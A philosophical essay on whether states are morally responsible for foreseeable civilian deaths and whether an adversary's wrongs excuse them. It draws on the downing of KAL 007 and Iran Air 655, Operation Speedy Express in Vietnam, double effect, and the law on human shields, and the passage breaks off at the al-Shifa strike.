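# A State's Moral Responsibility for the Foreseeable Harm It Does, and Whether an Adversary's Wrongs Excuse It

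## The two questions and the terms they need

Moral and political philosophers study the responsibility of states for foreseeable harm, and international law addresses a closely related subject. Such harm consists of deaths and injuries that follow from a government's policy and that the government expected, or would have expected had it taken reasonable care to find out. Examples include bombing that kills people who live near a target and selling arms to an ally that intends to attack a neighbour. Governments accused of causing such harm often reply that an enemy began the conflict, did some of the killing, or has a worse record. The United States and the Soviet Union both replied this way for decades during the Cold War, their rivalry from the late 1940s to about 1991.

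In September 1983, for example, a South Korean airliner, Korean Air Lines flight 007, left Anchorage for Seoul with 269 people on board and drifted north of its route until it crossed Soviet territory. A Soviet fighter pilot shot it down near the island of Sakhalin, killing everyone on board. Investigators for the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, found no evidence that the crew knew of the error, though it lasted more than five hours. They added in their *Summary of Findings and Conclusions* that Soviet ground controllers had assumed the plane was an American RC-135, a military reconnaissance aircraft.

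At first the Soviet government claimed that the intruder had flown on towards the Sea of Japan. On 6 September it admitted the attack. American diplomats in Moscow summarised the new statement that evening in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*. According to their summary, a fighter pilot had carried out an order "to stop the flight", and responsibility for the tragedy rested "wholly and fully" with the leaders of the United States, who had supposedly sent the airliner to spy. In the same statement, Soviet officials also cited the Soviet law on the state border, which in their view permitted the shot, and insisted that the pilots "could not have known" that the plane was civilian. V. A. Martynov quotes that last phrase in a review of the Soviet archives, the Wilson Center's *The South Korean Passenger Aircraft Incident (1983)* (1992).

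Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and any one could be false even if the others were true. A defender could combine them by arguing that American planners put a civilian plane where any country would open fire, and that the pilots acted legally and could not tell what they were shooting at.

The first question is whether a state is responsible for harm that it could foresee. The second is whether an adversary's wrongdoing changes the answer. Anyone who doesn't separate them will tend to accept "the Americans did wrong" as a reply to "did you kill these people?", even though the Americans may have done wrong and the state may also have killed them.

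### Cause, responsibility, blame and liability

"Responsible" has several meanings in English. Frost can be responsible for a burst pipe, which means only that frost caused it. A harbour master who is responsible for the lights on the quay has a duty to look after them. In the sense used here, responsibility is a relation between someone who acted and something that happened, and it can make blame, apology or compensation fitting.

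The philosopher Alex Kaiserman breaks this relation into three parts: how much the agent's conduct contributed to the outcome, how freely the agent acted, and whether the agent knew or should have known of the risk. If any one of these is entirely absent, the agent is not responsible. A woman who walks her dog in the park on a bright day helps to cause its death if lightning strikes it there, but she could not reasonably have foreseen the lightning. A kleptomaniac causes a loss but has no control over the theft. Causing an outcome is therefore necessary for this kind of responsibility but far from sufficient.

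Blame requires more than responsibility. Kaiserman imagines a network operator who diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of a hundred. She is responsible for that one death because she chose it knowingly, but she presumably deserves praise for the choice. A government could similarly accept that it was responsible for civilian deaths and still maintain that it acted rightly. Politicians are reluctant to say this because most listeners take "responsible" to mean "guilty".

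Liability is what an agent may have to pay or suffer as a result. It can be separate from everything else on the list, as the United States showed in 1988. On 3 July the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Eight days later the White House (1988) offered the victims' families money *ex gratia*, meaning as a favour, and explicitly denied any legal obligation. Liability also has a limit, which responsibility may not have. On the usual view a family's compensation should add up to what the family lost, so one payer's contribution lowers what the others owe. Much of the argument about blaming the enemy is about whether responsibility works the same way, so that one party's share reduces another's.

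### What the actor could have known

Harm is intended when it is the actor's aim or a means to that aim. An air force that burns houses to break a city's morale intends the burning. Harm is merely foreseen when the actor expects it as a side effect, as when the same air force attacks a rail yard expecting to harm the families who live beside it. Foreseeable harm includes all the harm the actor expected and any the actor would have expected after taking reasonable care to find out. Unforeseeable harm is harm the actor would not have expected even after taking such care.

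The Korean airliner shows why we need separate terms for "foreseen" and "foreseeable" harm. Soviet controllers intended to destroy the aircraft, but if their account is honest, they did not foresee that they would kill passengers. The investigators concluded that the Soviet command made no exhaustive effort to identify the plane, although some doubt about its identity apparently remained, and that time was short because the plane was about to leave Soviet airspace. Identification procedures exist to rule out possibilities like a lost airliner, so the passengers' deaths were foreseeable on any ordinary reading of reasonable care. The controllers' ignorance makes them less wicked than people who knowingly fire on civilians, but they are still responsible for the deaths.

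On Kaiserman's account, an actor need not foresee the particular outcome, as long as it knew or should have known of a sufficiently large risk of an outcome of that kind. A government that expects civilian deaths in a district therefore cannot excuse itself by saying it did not know who would die. The actor also need not understand how the harm comes about. Someone who kills with a gun that works by electric charge, believing it to be an ordinary gun, is no less responsible for the death because of that mistake. This matters a good deal when the harm comes about through an intervening agent, someone whose own free choice comes between the original act and the result.

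Reasonable care also depends on the actor's means. A state has embassies, analysts and an intelligence service, so it can foresee more than a private person who relies on newspapers. But the test is what officials could have foreseen with reasonable care when they made the decision, and deaths that seem inevitable to a historian may not have been obvious to them.

### Four pleas

A state that is responsible for foreseeable deaths can admit this and still reply in four ways. It can offer a justification, which is a reason that makes the harmful act right, all things considered. It can offer an excuse, which is a reason to blame it less, or not at all, for an act that was still wrong. It can claim an offset, meaning that its adversary's wrongs cancel or outweigh its own. Or it can argue that its critic lacks standing, meaning that the critic is not entitled to condemn it, whether or not the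 criticism is true.

American officials used several of these after the Iran Air shooting, and it is not always clear which one they had in mind. On the day of the shooting, Reagan (1988), in *Statement on the Destruction of an Iranian Jetliner*, called it a "proper defensive action", which is a justification. He added that the airliner had been heading directly for the Vincennes, that the ship was fighting Iranian boats, and that the aircraft had not heeded repeated warnings. Those facts could support the justification, but they could equally support only an excuse, if the best description is that a crew under attack made an understandable mistake and killed 290 people it had no good reason to kill.

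The White House went further on 11 July and laid responsibility on those who refused to end the war between Iran and Iraq, Iran above all. In one sentence, it held them responsible for the deaths of the airliner's passengers and of the "hundreds of thousands of other innocent victims" of that war. This comes close to an offset, since 290 deaths look small beside hundreds of thousands. Vice President George Bush was more careful at the United Nations. He said that Iran bore "a substantial measure of responsibility" for failing to divert the plane, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Faults Iran Role in Air Disaster* (1988). That wording leaves room for an American share of responsibility, while the Soviet wording of 1983 was meant to leave no room for a Soviet one.

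An adversary's wrongs can legitimately be part of a justification, as facts about danger. If Iranian boats are shooting at a ship, its captain may do things that would otherwise be wrong. They can also be part of an excuse. If American agencies had regularly disguised spy planes as airliners, the Soviet mistake over Sakhalin would have been easier to excuse. In both cases, what the enemy did is linked to what the state then did. An offset requires no such link, so any enemy crime from any time will serve. That makes it convenient but very hard to defend, because the passengers on the Korean plane had committed none of Washington's wrongs, and it is unclear how one government's misconduct could entitle another to harm third parties. Defenders who persist usually fall back on claiming that their policy prevented something worse. That may be right, but it is a justification, and it needs evidence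 about what the policy prevented.

Talk of provocation blurs the same line, because calling a response "provoked" can mean either that it was right or merely that it was an understandable human reaction. In a speech on the airliner, now in the Archives of Women's Political Communication, Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador to the United Nations, complained that Soviet officials spoke of American "provocation" and implied that it had made them fire.

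In September 1983, Reagan told Americans that there was "absolutely no justification, either legal or moral" for the Soviet attack (the text is in the Reagan Library). An Iranian listener might have quoted those words back at him five years later. The retort would have had some force against Reagan's standing to judge other people's shootings, but it could not have justified the Soviet attack. It would also have needed an argument that the two cases were alike, since the American crew was in a firefight and the Soviets were following an aircraft on its way out.

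### In what sense a state acts

A pilot fired the missiles at the Korean airliner, and many philosophers would hold only individuals responsible, not the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* distinguishes two kinds of sceptic: methodological individualists, who doubt that a group can be a moral agent distinct from its members, and normative individualists, who think collective responsibility is unfair to the members.

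Weber's definition of the state offers a modest answer to the methodological doubt. He defined it as a community that successfully claims the monopoly of legitimate force within a territory. When its officials use that force under its rules and in its name, the state acts. American diplomats inferred from the U.S. State Department summary that a fairly low-level command had decided to shoot. That would not make the shooting a private act, because the commander used authority that the Soviet state had conferred, and the Soviet government afterwards defended the result. A state can also respond to a wrong in ways that a retired colonel cannot, such as paying compensation from public funds or rewriting the rules of interception.

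Knowledge is the harder part, because one office of a state may know what another does not. Philosophers who write about corporations often discuss the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which sank off Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open, killing nearly two hundred people. A judge threw out the manslaughter cases against senior employees, and the company's disorder seems to have helped them, since nobody could prove that reports of earlier open-door sailings had reached them. Kaiserman traces responsibility backwards, as we do with a drunk driver who has no control at the moment of the crash. On this view, the people who left communication broken are responsible for what they later failed to hear. The same reasoning applies to a foreign ministry that arranges not to receive bad news.

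One can fairly hold a state responsible without holding every member at fault. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg uses the term "vicarious liability" for cases in which a whole group is held liable for what a few members did. Taxpayers who fund reparations are liable in this way. Whether citizens are also partly responsible themselves for what their state does is a separate question.

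### Weber's two ethics

The best-known argument that politicians must answer for what they could foresee comes from Weber's (1919) lecture *Politics as Vocation*. Weber contrasted two maxims. A person who follows an ethic of ultimate ends does what is right and, in the religious version, leaves the results with the Lord. A person who follows an ethic of responsibility must answer for the foreseeable results of their actions.

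The example is a convinced syndicalist, a revolutionary trade unionist. Proof that his action will strengthen the forces of reaction and deepen the oppression of his own class will not impress him. If good intentions produce bad results, he blames the world, other people's stupidity, or the God who made them stupid. The politician of responsibility takes people's average failings into account and claims no right to presume that they are good. He therefore cannot shift the results of his own conduct onto them, so far as he could foresee those results, and he says that the results "are ascribed to my action."

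Weber was thinking of followers and fellow citizens more than of enemies, but his reasoning easily extends to enemies. If a leader may not assume goodness in ordinary people, he can hardly assume it in a hostile army. A government that knows its rival will answer a raid with a massacre must therefore count the massacre among the raid's foreseeable results before it decides, and must not disown it afterwards. This does not reduce the rival's guilt for the massacre.

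Defenders of hard policies can appeal to the same lecture. Weber told admirers of the Sermon on the Mount that the politician must resist evil by force or else be responsible for its victory. Doing nothing also has foreseeable results, and a president who lets an ally fall has to answer for what the conquerors do. So the ethic of responsibility does not settle any Cold War case by itself. Weber denied that any ethics could establish when and how far a good end justifies dangerous means.

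Two asides in the lecture bear on quarrels between adversaries. Weber thought it "utterly ridiculous" for supporters of revolutionary violence to denounce the old regime's politicians for using the same means, however justified they were in rejecting its aims. This is a good objection to their standing to condemn, because it leaves the merits of the aims alone. Weber also despised the use of ethics for "being in the right", both by victors who claimed they had won because they were right and by people who searched for the guilty party after a war. He thought questions of past guilt were politically sterile compared with responsibility for the future.

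That is in tension with the demand that politicians take responsibility for their results, since nobody can do so without looking back at them. Weber was probably objecting to the use of guilt as a bargaining tool between nations, and the politician in his lecture accepts the consequences without waiting to be accused. A mature politician who feels the weight of consequences may still reach a point where he says "Here I stand; I can do no other", and Weber concluded that the two ethics then supplement each other rather than simply compete.

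### The fixed-sum view

The Soviet phrase "wholly and fully" reflects a picture of responsibility as a fixed quantity. Any share assigned to the United States reduces the Soviet Union's, and if the United States bears all of it, the Soviet Union bears none. Everyday talk of "sharing" and "shifting" responsibility encourages this picture. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman attacked it in 1985, partly on the practical ground that, if it were correct, a wrongdoer could reduce his own responsibility by inviting friends to join in. Kaiserman has since named it the pie fallacy.

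Kaiserman instead proposes that how responsible an agent is depends entirely on facts about that agent, the outcome, and the relations between the two, though other people may bring those facts about. If someone slips a man a drug that destroys his self-control, the man is not responsible for his violence, because he had no control. The same would be true if he had lost control by eating the wrong mushroom.

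Three cases test the principle. Kaiserman adapted them from a pair that the philosopher Sara Bernstein used to pose a puzzle in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*. In One Assassin, A shoots the victim dead. In Two Assassins, A and B, acting independently, shoot the victim at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have been fatal. In Hardy Victim, A and B do the same, but the victim is unusually tough, and it takes both bullets to cause death.

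| | One Assassin | Two Assassins | Hardy Victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was A's bullet enough to kill? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Would the victim have lived if A had not fired? | Yes | No | Yes |

Zimmerman and Kaiserman agree that in Two Assassins, A and B are each fully responsible for the same death, which is impossible on the fixed-sum view. A's bullet killed the victim just as it did when A acted alone, and adding B does not weaken the connection between A's act and the death. The same is true of B.

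However, in Two Assassins the victim would have died whatever A did, so A seems to matter less. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern turned this intuition into a formula in 2004. On their account, an agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make the outcome depend on that agent's act. In One Assassin the death already depends on A, so N is 0 and A scores 1. In Two Assassins we must remove B's shot to make the death depend on A, so N is 1 and A scores 1/2. With a hundred assassins, each scores 1/100, and Bernstein notes that many people feel that the sheer number lessens each one's responsibility.

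Kaiserman suspects that the feeling is another instance of the pie fallacy. When a motion passes by 100 votes to 99, the formula gives every member of the majority a score of 1, the same as a lone voter who carries a motion 1–0, yet responsibility seems more thinly spread in the larger vote. The impression apparently depends on how many people were involved, regardless of what the outcome depended on. It may also come from the fact that people have more excuse when everybody is doing the same thing, because it is harder to see that it is wrong and harder to refrain. Letting A plead that the victim would have died anyway is also a problem, because B can plead the same. If we accept the plea from both, nobody is responsible for the death of a man killed by two gunshots.

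The two critics of the fixed-sum view disagree about Hardy Victim. Kaiserman holds that A is less responsible because A's bullet only contributed to the killing, and that how much less depends on how the two contributions compare. B's guilt is irrelevant, since A's contribution would be just as small if B were replaced by a gun that went off by accident on a shelf.

Zimmerman thinks responsibility is not reduced even here, because a shot's effect always depends on circumstances, such as the absence of a wall or a bulletproof vest, and B's bullet is one more of them. Kaiserman answers that when we ask who is responsible, we treat some facts as background and others as causes, and that a missing vest is background while a second gunman is a cause. This seems right about assassins. But Kaiserman allows that our choice of background reflects our views about what is normal and proper, and hostile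 governments disagree about that. Soviet officials treated firing on an intruder as the normal response and the intrusion as the cause of the deaths, while American officials treated a stray airliner as an ordinary mishap and the missile as the cause.

Bernstein doubts that Hardy Victim has one correct reading. If causing a death means supplying what produces it, each assassin supplied only part. If it means making a difference to whether the victim dies, each did so fully, since either could have saved the victim by not firing. Bernstein adds a case in which five soldiers must all press their buttons to launch a weapon at a group of children. One soldier declines, and the children live. That soldier could prevent the deaths alone, which no one in Two Assassins could do. On the difference-making reading, a state whose policy kills only in combination with its enemy's conduct is, if anything,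 more responsible for the deaths.

In any case, an agent's blame may not match its share in causing the harm. Both assassins in Hardy Victim believed that one bullet would be enough, and it was luck that they were wrong. Huzeyfe Demirtas, in *Against resultant moral luck* (2022), argues that the idea of degrees of causation counts against the view that causing more makes an agent more responsible.

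Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, go further and argue that causation need not come in degrees at all. In their example, several people each tip the same amount of poison into a lake, but almost all of one person's poison evaporates. A person whose poison stayed in the water is more culpable because he caused more pollution, and we need not add that he was "more of a cause". This is often the sensible way to count deaths in war. Many are caused by one side's bombs or bullets alone and can be attributed to that side without any theory of shares, whatever the enemy was doing elsewhere. The method helps less when a single death required the actions of both sides, because a death cannot be divided like a quantity of poison.

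The Korean airliner would have been such a case if, as the Soviets alleged and contrary to the investigators' evidence, American officials had deliberately sent passengers over Sakhalin as cover for spying. Those officials would have been responsible, perhaps fully, for 269 deaths. The Soviet commanders would still have chosen to fire, for reasons of their own, at a plane they had not bothered to identify. They might have had a better excuse, but they would have been no less responsible for the deaths.

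## Vietnam and the killing of civilians among whom guerrillas hid

American officers in Vietnam accused their enemy of deliberately putting civilians in harm's way. They had better grounds than Soviet officials, who never produced good evidence for a similar charge about the Korean passengers. From 1965 to 1973 American troops fought for the government of South Vietnam against communist North Vietnam and its southern allies, the guerrillas whom Americans called the Viet Cong. The guerrillas lived in farming villages and often fought from them. When American fire killed villagers, officials could reply that an enemy who hides among civilians is to blame for their deaths.

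A guerrilla who shoots from a family's house, knowing that return fire will hit the family, is responsible for what happens to them. The dispute is over whether this excuses the people who fire back.

### Operation Speedy Express

The Mekong Delta, south-west of Saigon, was rice country with nearly six million inhabitants. State Department officials feared that a large American force could not fight there without killing a great many civilians, the journalist Nick Turse reported in Type Investigations (2008). Henry Cabot Lodge hesitated for the same reason while he was ambassador in Saigon, according to Kevin Buckley's *Pacification's Deadly Price* (Newsweek, 1972). American officials therefore foresaw the harm well before it happened.

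In late 1968, with peace talks under way in Paris, the American command set out to bring as much of the Delta as possible under Saigon's control. The Ninth Infantry Division, under Major General Julian Ewell, carried out Operation Speedy Express from December 1968 to May 1969, mostly in Kien Hoa province. The operation used 8,000 infantrymen, fifty artillery pieces, fifty helicopters and 3,381 fighter-bomber strikes. The division reported 10,899 enemy dead and 267 of its own. It captured 748 weapons, about one for every fifteen enemy dead it reported. In one week of April, according to The American Conservative, it counted 699 guerrillas killed, lost one American and captured nine weapons.

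Army spokesmen said that so few weapons were captured relative to the reported dead because guerrillas died before they could reach their rifles, dropped them in canals, or had never had any. They also said that most of the killing happened at night or from the air, and that searching booby-trapped ground for guns would have got soldiers killed. Some of this is plausible, but Turse pointed out in Truthdig's *Mortal Sins of Omission* that South Vietnamese troops in the Delta captured more than eleven times as many weapons over the same months. Within the division, Major Edwin Deagle found that one of its ten infantry battalions had taken 40 per cent of the captured weapons, a disparity that is hard to explain by rifles lost in canals. Still, nobody can calculate the number of dead civilians from the weapons, because lost rifles, unarmed porters and bodies that officers invented would all raise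 the number of reported dead per captured weapon.

Buckley and his colleague Alex Shimkin looked for other evidence. During the operation, doctors at the civilian hospital in Ben Tre, the capital of Kien Hoa, treated 1,882 people with war wounds. American fire had wounded 1,431 of them and the Viet Cong 451. In March 1969, the division's record month, American fire wounded 343 and the Viet Cong 25. These records show that American fire caused most of the war wounds around Ben Tre, but not what the gunners thought they were shooting at.

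An American official with long experience of the Delta told Buckley that at least 5,000 of the reported enemy dead were noncombatants. The guerrillas' political organisation, the National Liberation Front, had put the civilian dead at 3,000 for the first four months. In 1972 Army investigators wrote that "a fairly solid case" existed for between 5,000 and 7,000 civilian casualties, an estimate the Army did not release for decades. Writers often quote this as a count of the dead, but military casualty figures normally include the wounded. HistoryNet's *Praising 'Unparalled' Pioneers of Tactical Innovation*, a review sympathetic to Ewell's methods, also cites the conclusion and attributes it to the Army's Inspector General.

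Much of what we know about Speedy Express comes through Turse. In *Misrepresenting Atrocities*, the historians Kulik and Zinoman (2014) accuse him of choosing evidence to fit his politics and citing testimony that does not support his claims. Their main example is a different killing, by marines at Trieu Ai in 1967. Speedy Express is better documented, since Buckley published his findings decades before Turse wrote and the highest estimate of civilian deaths is the Army's own.

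Several officers warned Ewell or argued with him. Deagle told him that pressure on the artillery would "end up killing a lot of civilians". Robert Gard, who commanded the division's artillery, quarrelled with him about shelling a village from which mortars had fired. In April 1969 a senior officer told the Associated Press that the Americans had certainly killed innocent civilians, "but so do the South Vietnamese". He denied that the Americans had done so deliberately. His remark about the South Vietnamese set American killings against those of an ally rather than the enemy.

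In May 1970 an anonymous soldier, now known as the Concerned Sergeant, wrote to General William Westmoreland, the Army's chief of staff, alleging killing on the scale of "a My Lay each month for over a year". He was referring to the My Lai massacre of 1968, in which American troops murdered more than 500 villagers. A veteran who reviewed the letter for the Army's lawyers thought the pressure to kill indiscriminately, or to count every dead Vietnamese as an enemy, would be almost irresistible for officers whose careers depended on body counts. The Army secretary, Stanley Resor, discussed the matter with Creighton Abrams, the commander in Vietnam. Abrams had already learned of mass killings from American advisers' reports in 1969, according to Common Dreams' *The Pentagon Book Club* (2010). In September 1971 Army leaders stopped an investigation that had barely started.

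These later reports show that Ewell's superiors knew enough to investigate and chose not to, which was a separate wrong, but they cannot show what Ewell himself foresaw in December 1968. Ewell's deputy, Ira Hunt, denied in 2006 that the division had fired artillery near villages or that the stress on body counts had led to mass killing. He said the Army had kept civilian deaths "down to the absolute minimum". But Gard remembered no restrictions on firing in or near villages.

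### Double effect, condition by condition

An officer could admit that he foresaw civilian deaths and still claim a justification. The usual one is the doctrine of double effect, which Catholic theologians developed from a passage by Thomas Aquinas on self-defence. According to Harry Gould, in *Rethinking Intention and Double Effect*, a person may do something with a foreseen bad effect if it meets four conditions:

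1. The act is permissible in itself.
2. The person intends only the good effect.
3. The bad effect is neither the means to the good effect nor its cause.
4. The good is great enough to be proportionate to the harm.

Gould illustrates the doctrine with two planners who bomb the same site. The strategic bomber wants to destroy a war factory and expects people nearby to die, while the terror bomber wants to kill those people to frighten the rest into surrender. The same number may die in each case, but the doctrine can justify only the strategic bomber.

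On most views, attacking armed guerrillas in wartime is permissible in itself, so a crew that fired at a guerrilla squad and also hit a family could meet the first condition, but a crew that shot anyone who ran could not. The Concerned Sergeant wrote that helicopter crews would hover over a man in a field until he got scared and ran, and then shoot him. Villagers told Buckley and Shimkin that people ran because the helicopters terrified them.

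"Nobody ever gave direct orders to 'shoot civilians' that I know of," the sergeant wrote. But a gunner who shoots a running man is trying to kill that man. If the man was a farmer, he was still the target, and his death was not a side effect of an attack on someone else. The gunner either mistook him for a guerrilla or didn't care who he was. A mistake can excuse the killing but not justify it, and how far it excuses depends on how much trouble the gunner and his commanders took to find out who the man was. The doctrine of double effect can justify killing bystanders as a side effect, but many of the dead in Kien Hoa seem to have been targets.

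Body counts cause trouble for the condition that harm to civilians must not be a means to the end. Officers won promotion, and their men won decorations and rest, by reporting enemy dead. Jeffrey Record, an American adviser in the Delta, watched gunships kill some boys and the water buffalo they were tending, and wrote that the official count of Viet Cong dead included both. A child's death could therefore raise an officer's count as much as a guerrilla's. Harm to civilians also helped the state achieve its aim of controlling the province, since bombardment drove people off the land and government troops moved into what was left. A common test is whether the actor would have been disappointed if the civilians had somehow survived. Gould's strategic bomber would be relieved, but an officer who wanted a higher count would have had fewer deaths to report.

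On proportionality, Buckley reported that the Viet Cong's share of the province fell from 45 to 24 per cent and that the operation had supposedly pacified about 120,000 people. If 5,000 noncombatants died, one died for every twenty-four people "pacified". John Paul Vann, who ran the American pacification programme in the Delta and believed in it, found that the division had alienated the population. Bombing may also drive people to join the guerrillas, as historians have argued about Cambodia. By the summer of 1972 Saigon was losing its hold on parts of the Delta, although it would be unfair to judge a decision made in 1968 by that.

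The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick denied that we can escape responsibility for foreseen consequences by saying we did not want them. He was right, but a person can be responsible for a harm and still be justified in causing it, so his point does not refute the doctrine of double effect. Gould thinks the doctrine's real fault is that it permits too much. He borrows an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman, in which a marathon runner knows that the race will wear down his shoes. The runner does not intend or plan to wear them down, yet he does so intentionally. In the same way, a planner who bombs a factory next to a village, knowing that villagers will die, kills them intentionally without intending their deaths. He owes them more than an assurance that he had no such intention.

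### Anscombe on renaming what one does

The Catholic philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe defended the distinction between intended and foreseen harm but was scathing about how people used it. In "War and Murder" (1961) she argued that no absolute prohibition could survive without this distinction. If I am as responsible for what happens when I refuse to act as for what I do, then anyone who threatens to kill two people unless I murder one can make me a murderer whether I comply or refuse. Weber's politician of responsibility faces a similar predicament.

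Anscombe thought, however, that Catholics had corrupted the doctrine by treating intention as a private mental event that a person can produce at will. On that theory, a bomber could make the deaths of the people below accidental just by telling himself that he means to do something else. She gave the example of a servant who holds the ladder for his burglar master and says he intends only to keep his job. But holding the ladder is how he keeps his job, so he intends to hold it. Anscombe thought that we discover people's intentions by asking why they are doing what they are doing. The answer has to fit what they do, and they intend the means they choose as well as the end.

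The sergeant's letters describe the abuse almost word for word. An artillery observer would refuse to shell a village because his map marked it as populated. The battalion commander would curse over the radio and declare a "contact" with the enemy, and the observer would fire, although the company was not in contact with anyone. The declaration let the unit describe the shelling differently, but the shells still fell on the village. Major William Taylor remembered flying with Hunt when the door gunner killed two people in a rice paddy. Hunt told him that they were Viet Cong because they wore black pajamas. Taylor said he thought farm workers wore them too, and Hunt replied that they did not in that area.

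Anscombe also rejected the idea that people become fair targets because their ordinary lives are inconvenient to an army. She held that those who merely grow crops and make clothes are innocent in the relevant sense, and that killing them in order to win is murder. If an attacker can reach his enemy only by targeting something that contains large numbers of innocent people, she argued, he cannot call their deaths accidental. This rules out most of the division's use of free-fire zones, areas that South Vietnamese officials had approved in advance for bombing and shelling. It is less helpful for judging a patrol that comes under fire from a tree line with a house behind it, because the soldiers are aiming at the gunman.

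### Walzer and the soldier's risk

Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, discussed that kind of case in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He thought that not intending civilian deaths was too easy a standard. Soldiers must also aim to reduce the deaths they foresee, even at greater risk to themselves. His example comes from Frank Richards, a British soldier of the First World War whose job was to throw bombs into cellars where Germans might be hiding. Richards and his companion shouted down first, which gave any German a chance to shoot them, and on one occasion the warning saved the civilians inside.

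Kulik and Zinoman's account of Trieu Ai contains a close parallel. One night, hours after a booby trap had killed a member of their company, a marine patrol heard voices in a bunker. Someone called in Vietnamese for the people inside to come out. Nobody did, so the marines threw in grenades and shot the figures that emerged, some of them children. At the next bunker people came out when the marines called, and the patrol led the women and children across a river to safety. That same night a rifleman on another patrol shot an unarmed woman in the back. The investigating officer recommended dropping the charges against the lieutenant who led the first patrol. A court-martial acquitted the rifleman.

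Walzer's test separates these cases better than asking about intention does, because the lieutenant's men took a risk and the rifleman took none. One shout may not have been enough, at night and in a language the marines barely spoke. During Speedy Express, officers turned down precautions that would have burdened them very little. The sergeant wrote that the artillery observer wanted to wait until dark and correct his aim with shells that burst in the air, to spare the houses. The colonel insisted on high explosive immediately.

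Walzer thinks soldiers must accept some risk to spare civilians, but not so much that the operation would almost certainly fail or could never be repeated. Critics think even this is too much to ask. Asa Kasher, a philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, argued in 2005 that a state owes more to its own soldiers than to foreign civilians who live near terrorists and are not under its control. Most conscripts, after all, did not choose to serve. Even if this argument is sound, it fits the Delta badly, because the villagers were citizens of the country the Americans had come to protect.

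Walzer thought that guerrillas who dress as peasants and shoot from among them are responsible for inviting attacks on the peasants. More contentiously, he thought that if guerrillas have so much support that an army can defeat them only by making war on the population, the army cannot win and should not, since such support gives the guerrillas a right to govern. Much of Kien Hoa seems to fit this description. Buckley wrote that Viet Cong soldiers' children went to the Front's schools and that many residents saw Saigon as an alien power. "Hiding among civilians" poorly describes a guerrilla who lives with his wife and parents in the village where he was born. But it is hard to measure how much people support an armed movement they live under. Kulik and Zinoman cite estimates that communist forces killed more than 36,000 noncombatants between 1957 and 1972 and abducted nearly 60,000.

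### Lewy's defence and the replies

Those estimates come from the political scientist Guenter Lewy, whose *America in Vietnam* (1978) is the fullest scholarly defence of the American conduct of the war. Lewy argued that the guerrillas had brought the fighting into the hamlets by fortifying them, and that the law of war allowed an army to attack a hamlet its enemy had made a military position. He maintained that American commanders had tried hard to limit the damage, and that civilians suffered less than they had in the Second World War or in Korea. In a later essay he wrote that "immoral conduct must involve immoral intentions". He therefore distinguished free-fire zones in Vietnam from the terror bombing of cities in the Second World War, whose planners had intended to kill civilians.

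Lewy conceded that the free use of air strikes, artillery and gunships in a region as crowded as the Delta "undoubtedly caused havoc". His figures on communist killings also correct an imbalance, since American writers have produced many books on My Lai and few on the communists' massacre of some 3,000 people at Hue in 1968. But the murders in Hue have no bearing on whether a farmer in Kien Hoa had to die. Kulik and Zinoman likewise argue that the communist killings are no less grave even though Americans may have been the more murderous side.

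Walzer replied that the laws of war were so vague and incomplete that anyone could easily assemble a brief for the defence. Theodore Draper, another critic, accused Lewy of taking refuge in narrow legalisms. According to the linguist and political writer Noam Chomsky, Lewy attributed American torture to frustration at an unseen enemy and resentment over casualties, and South Vietnamese torture partly to underpaid guards, but treated similar explanations for communist cruelty with sarcasm. Chomsky's complaint about inconsistent standards is fair, and it would apply equally to a historian who did the reverse.

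The weakest part of Lewy's case is the claim that wrongdoing requires a wrongful intention. A landlord who never has the boiler inspected doesn't intend an explosion, but we still blame him if it explodes. The writer Norman Podhoretz defended Lewy by asking what was immoral about the maxim "Expend Shells Not Men". Nothing is immoral about it if the shells land on enemy soldiers, but in a populated area it shifts the danger from the army's own soldiers to the residents, who have no say. The comparison with earlier wars is more useful because it gives us some idea of how much care armies take, but a lower rate of civilian deaths than in Korea does not show how many of the deaths in the Delta were avoidable.

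### The law on human shields

In 1977, eight years after Speedy Express, governments adopted Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which directly addresses the plea that the enemy hid among civilians. Article 51(7) forbids a party to a war to use the presence or movements of civilians to protect military targets from attack or to shield its own operations. Under Article 51(8), a violation of that rule does not release the other side from its legal duties to the civilians. These include the duties in Article 57 to check that a target is military, take feasible precautions, and cancel an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Under Article 50(3), a population remains civilian even if some fighters live among it.

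This is incompatible with the fixed-sum view of responsibility. The guerrilla commander who herds villagers around his gun breaks the law, and so does the pilot who then bombs them without regard to their number. Neither man's offence reduces the other's. Some of Ewell's men would also have violated the rule. The sergeant wrote that soldiers commonly made unarmed civilians walk ahead of a unit to set off mines, and village elders told Buckley and Shimkin of thirty people who had died that way.

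The Protocol did not exist in 1969, and the United States signed it but has never ratified it, so no one can be convicted under it for what happened in Kien Hoa. Lawyers also disagree about how much it settles. Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli authority on the law of war, accepts that the attacker's duties remain, but argues that when we judge whether civilian deaths are excessive, we must allow for the enemy's deliberate effort to raise the number. Otherwise, he fears, the law rewards whoever hides behind the most people. The worry is serious, because an army that never fires at shielded guns gives its enemy a reason to shield all of them. But Dinstein's allowance gives less weight to the lives of the civilians used as shields, and a child whom a gunman drags in front of him has done nothing to make her life count for less.

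### Al-Shifa and how much intention matters

Sam Harris, an American writer on religion and ethics, has more recently defended Lewy's view that intentions decide the matter. On 7 August 1998 the terrorist group al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania and killed 224 people. Thirteen days later President Clinton ordered a missile attack on al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical factory near Khartoum in Sudan. American officials maintained that the factory was making an ingredient of nerve gas and had links to al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden. Their evidence, chiefly a soil sample, has persuaded few outside experts. The missiles killed a night watchman, but the argument over the attack is about people who may have died afterwards for lack of medicine.

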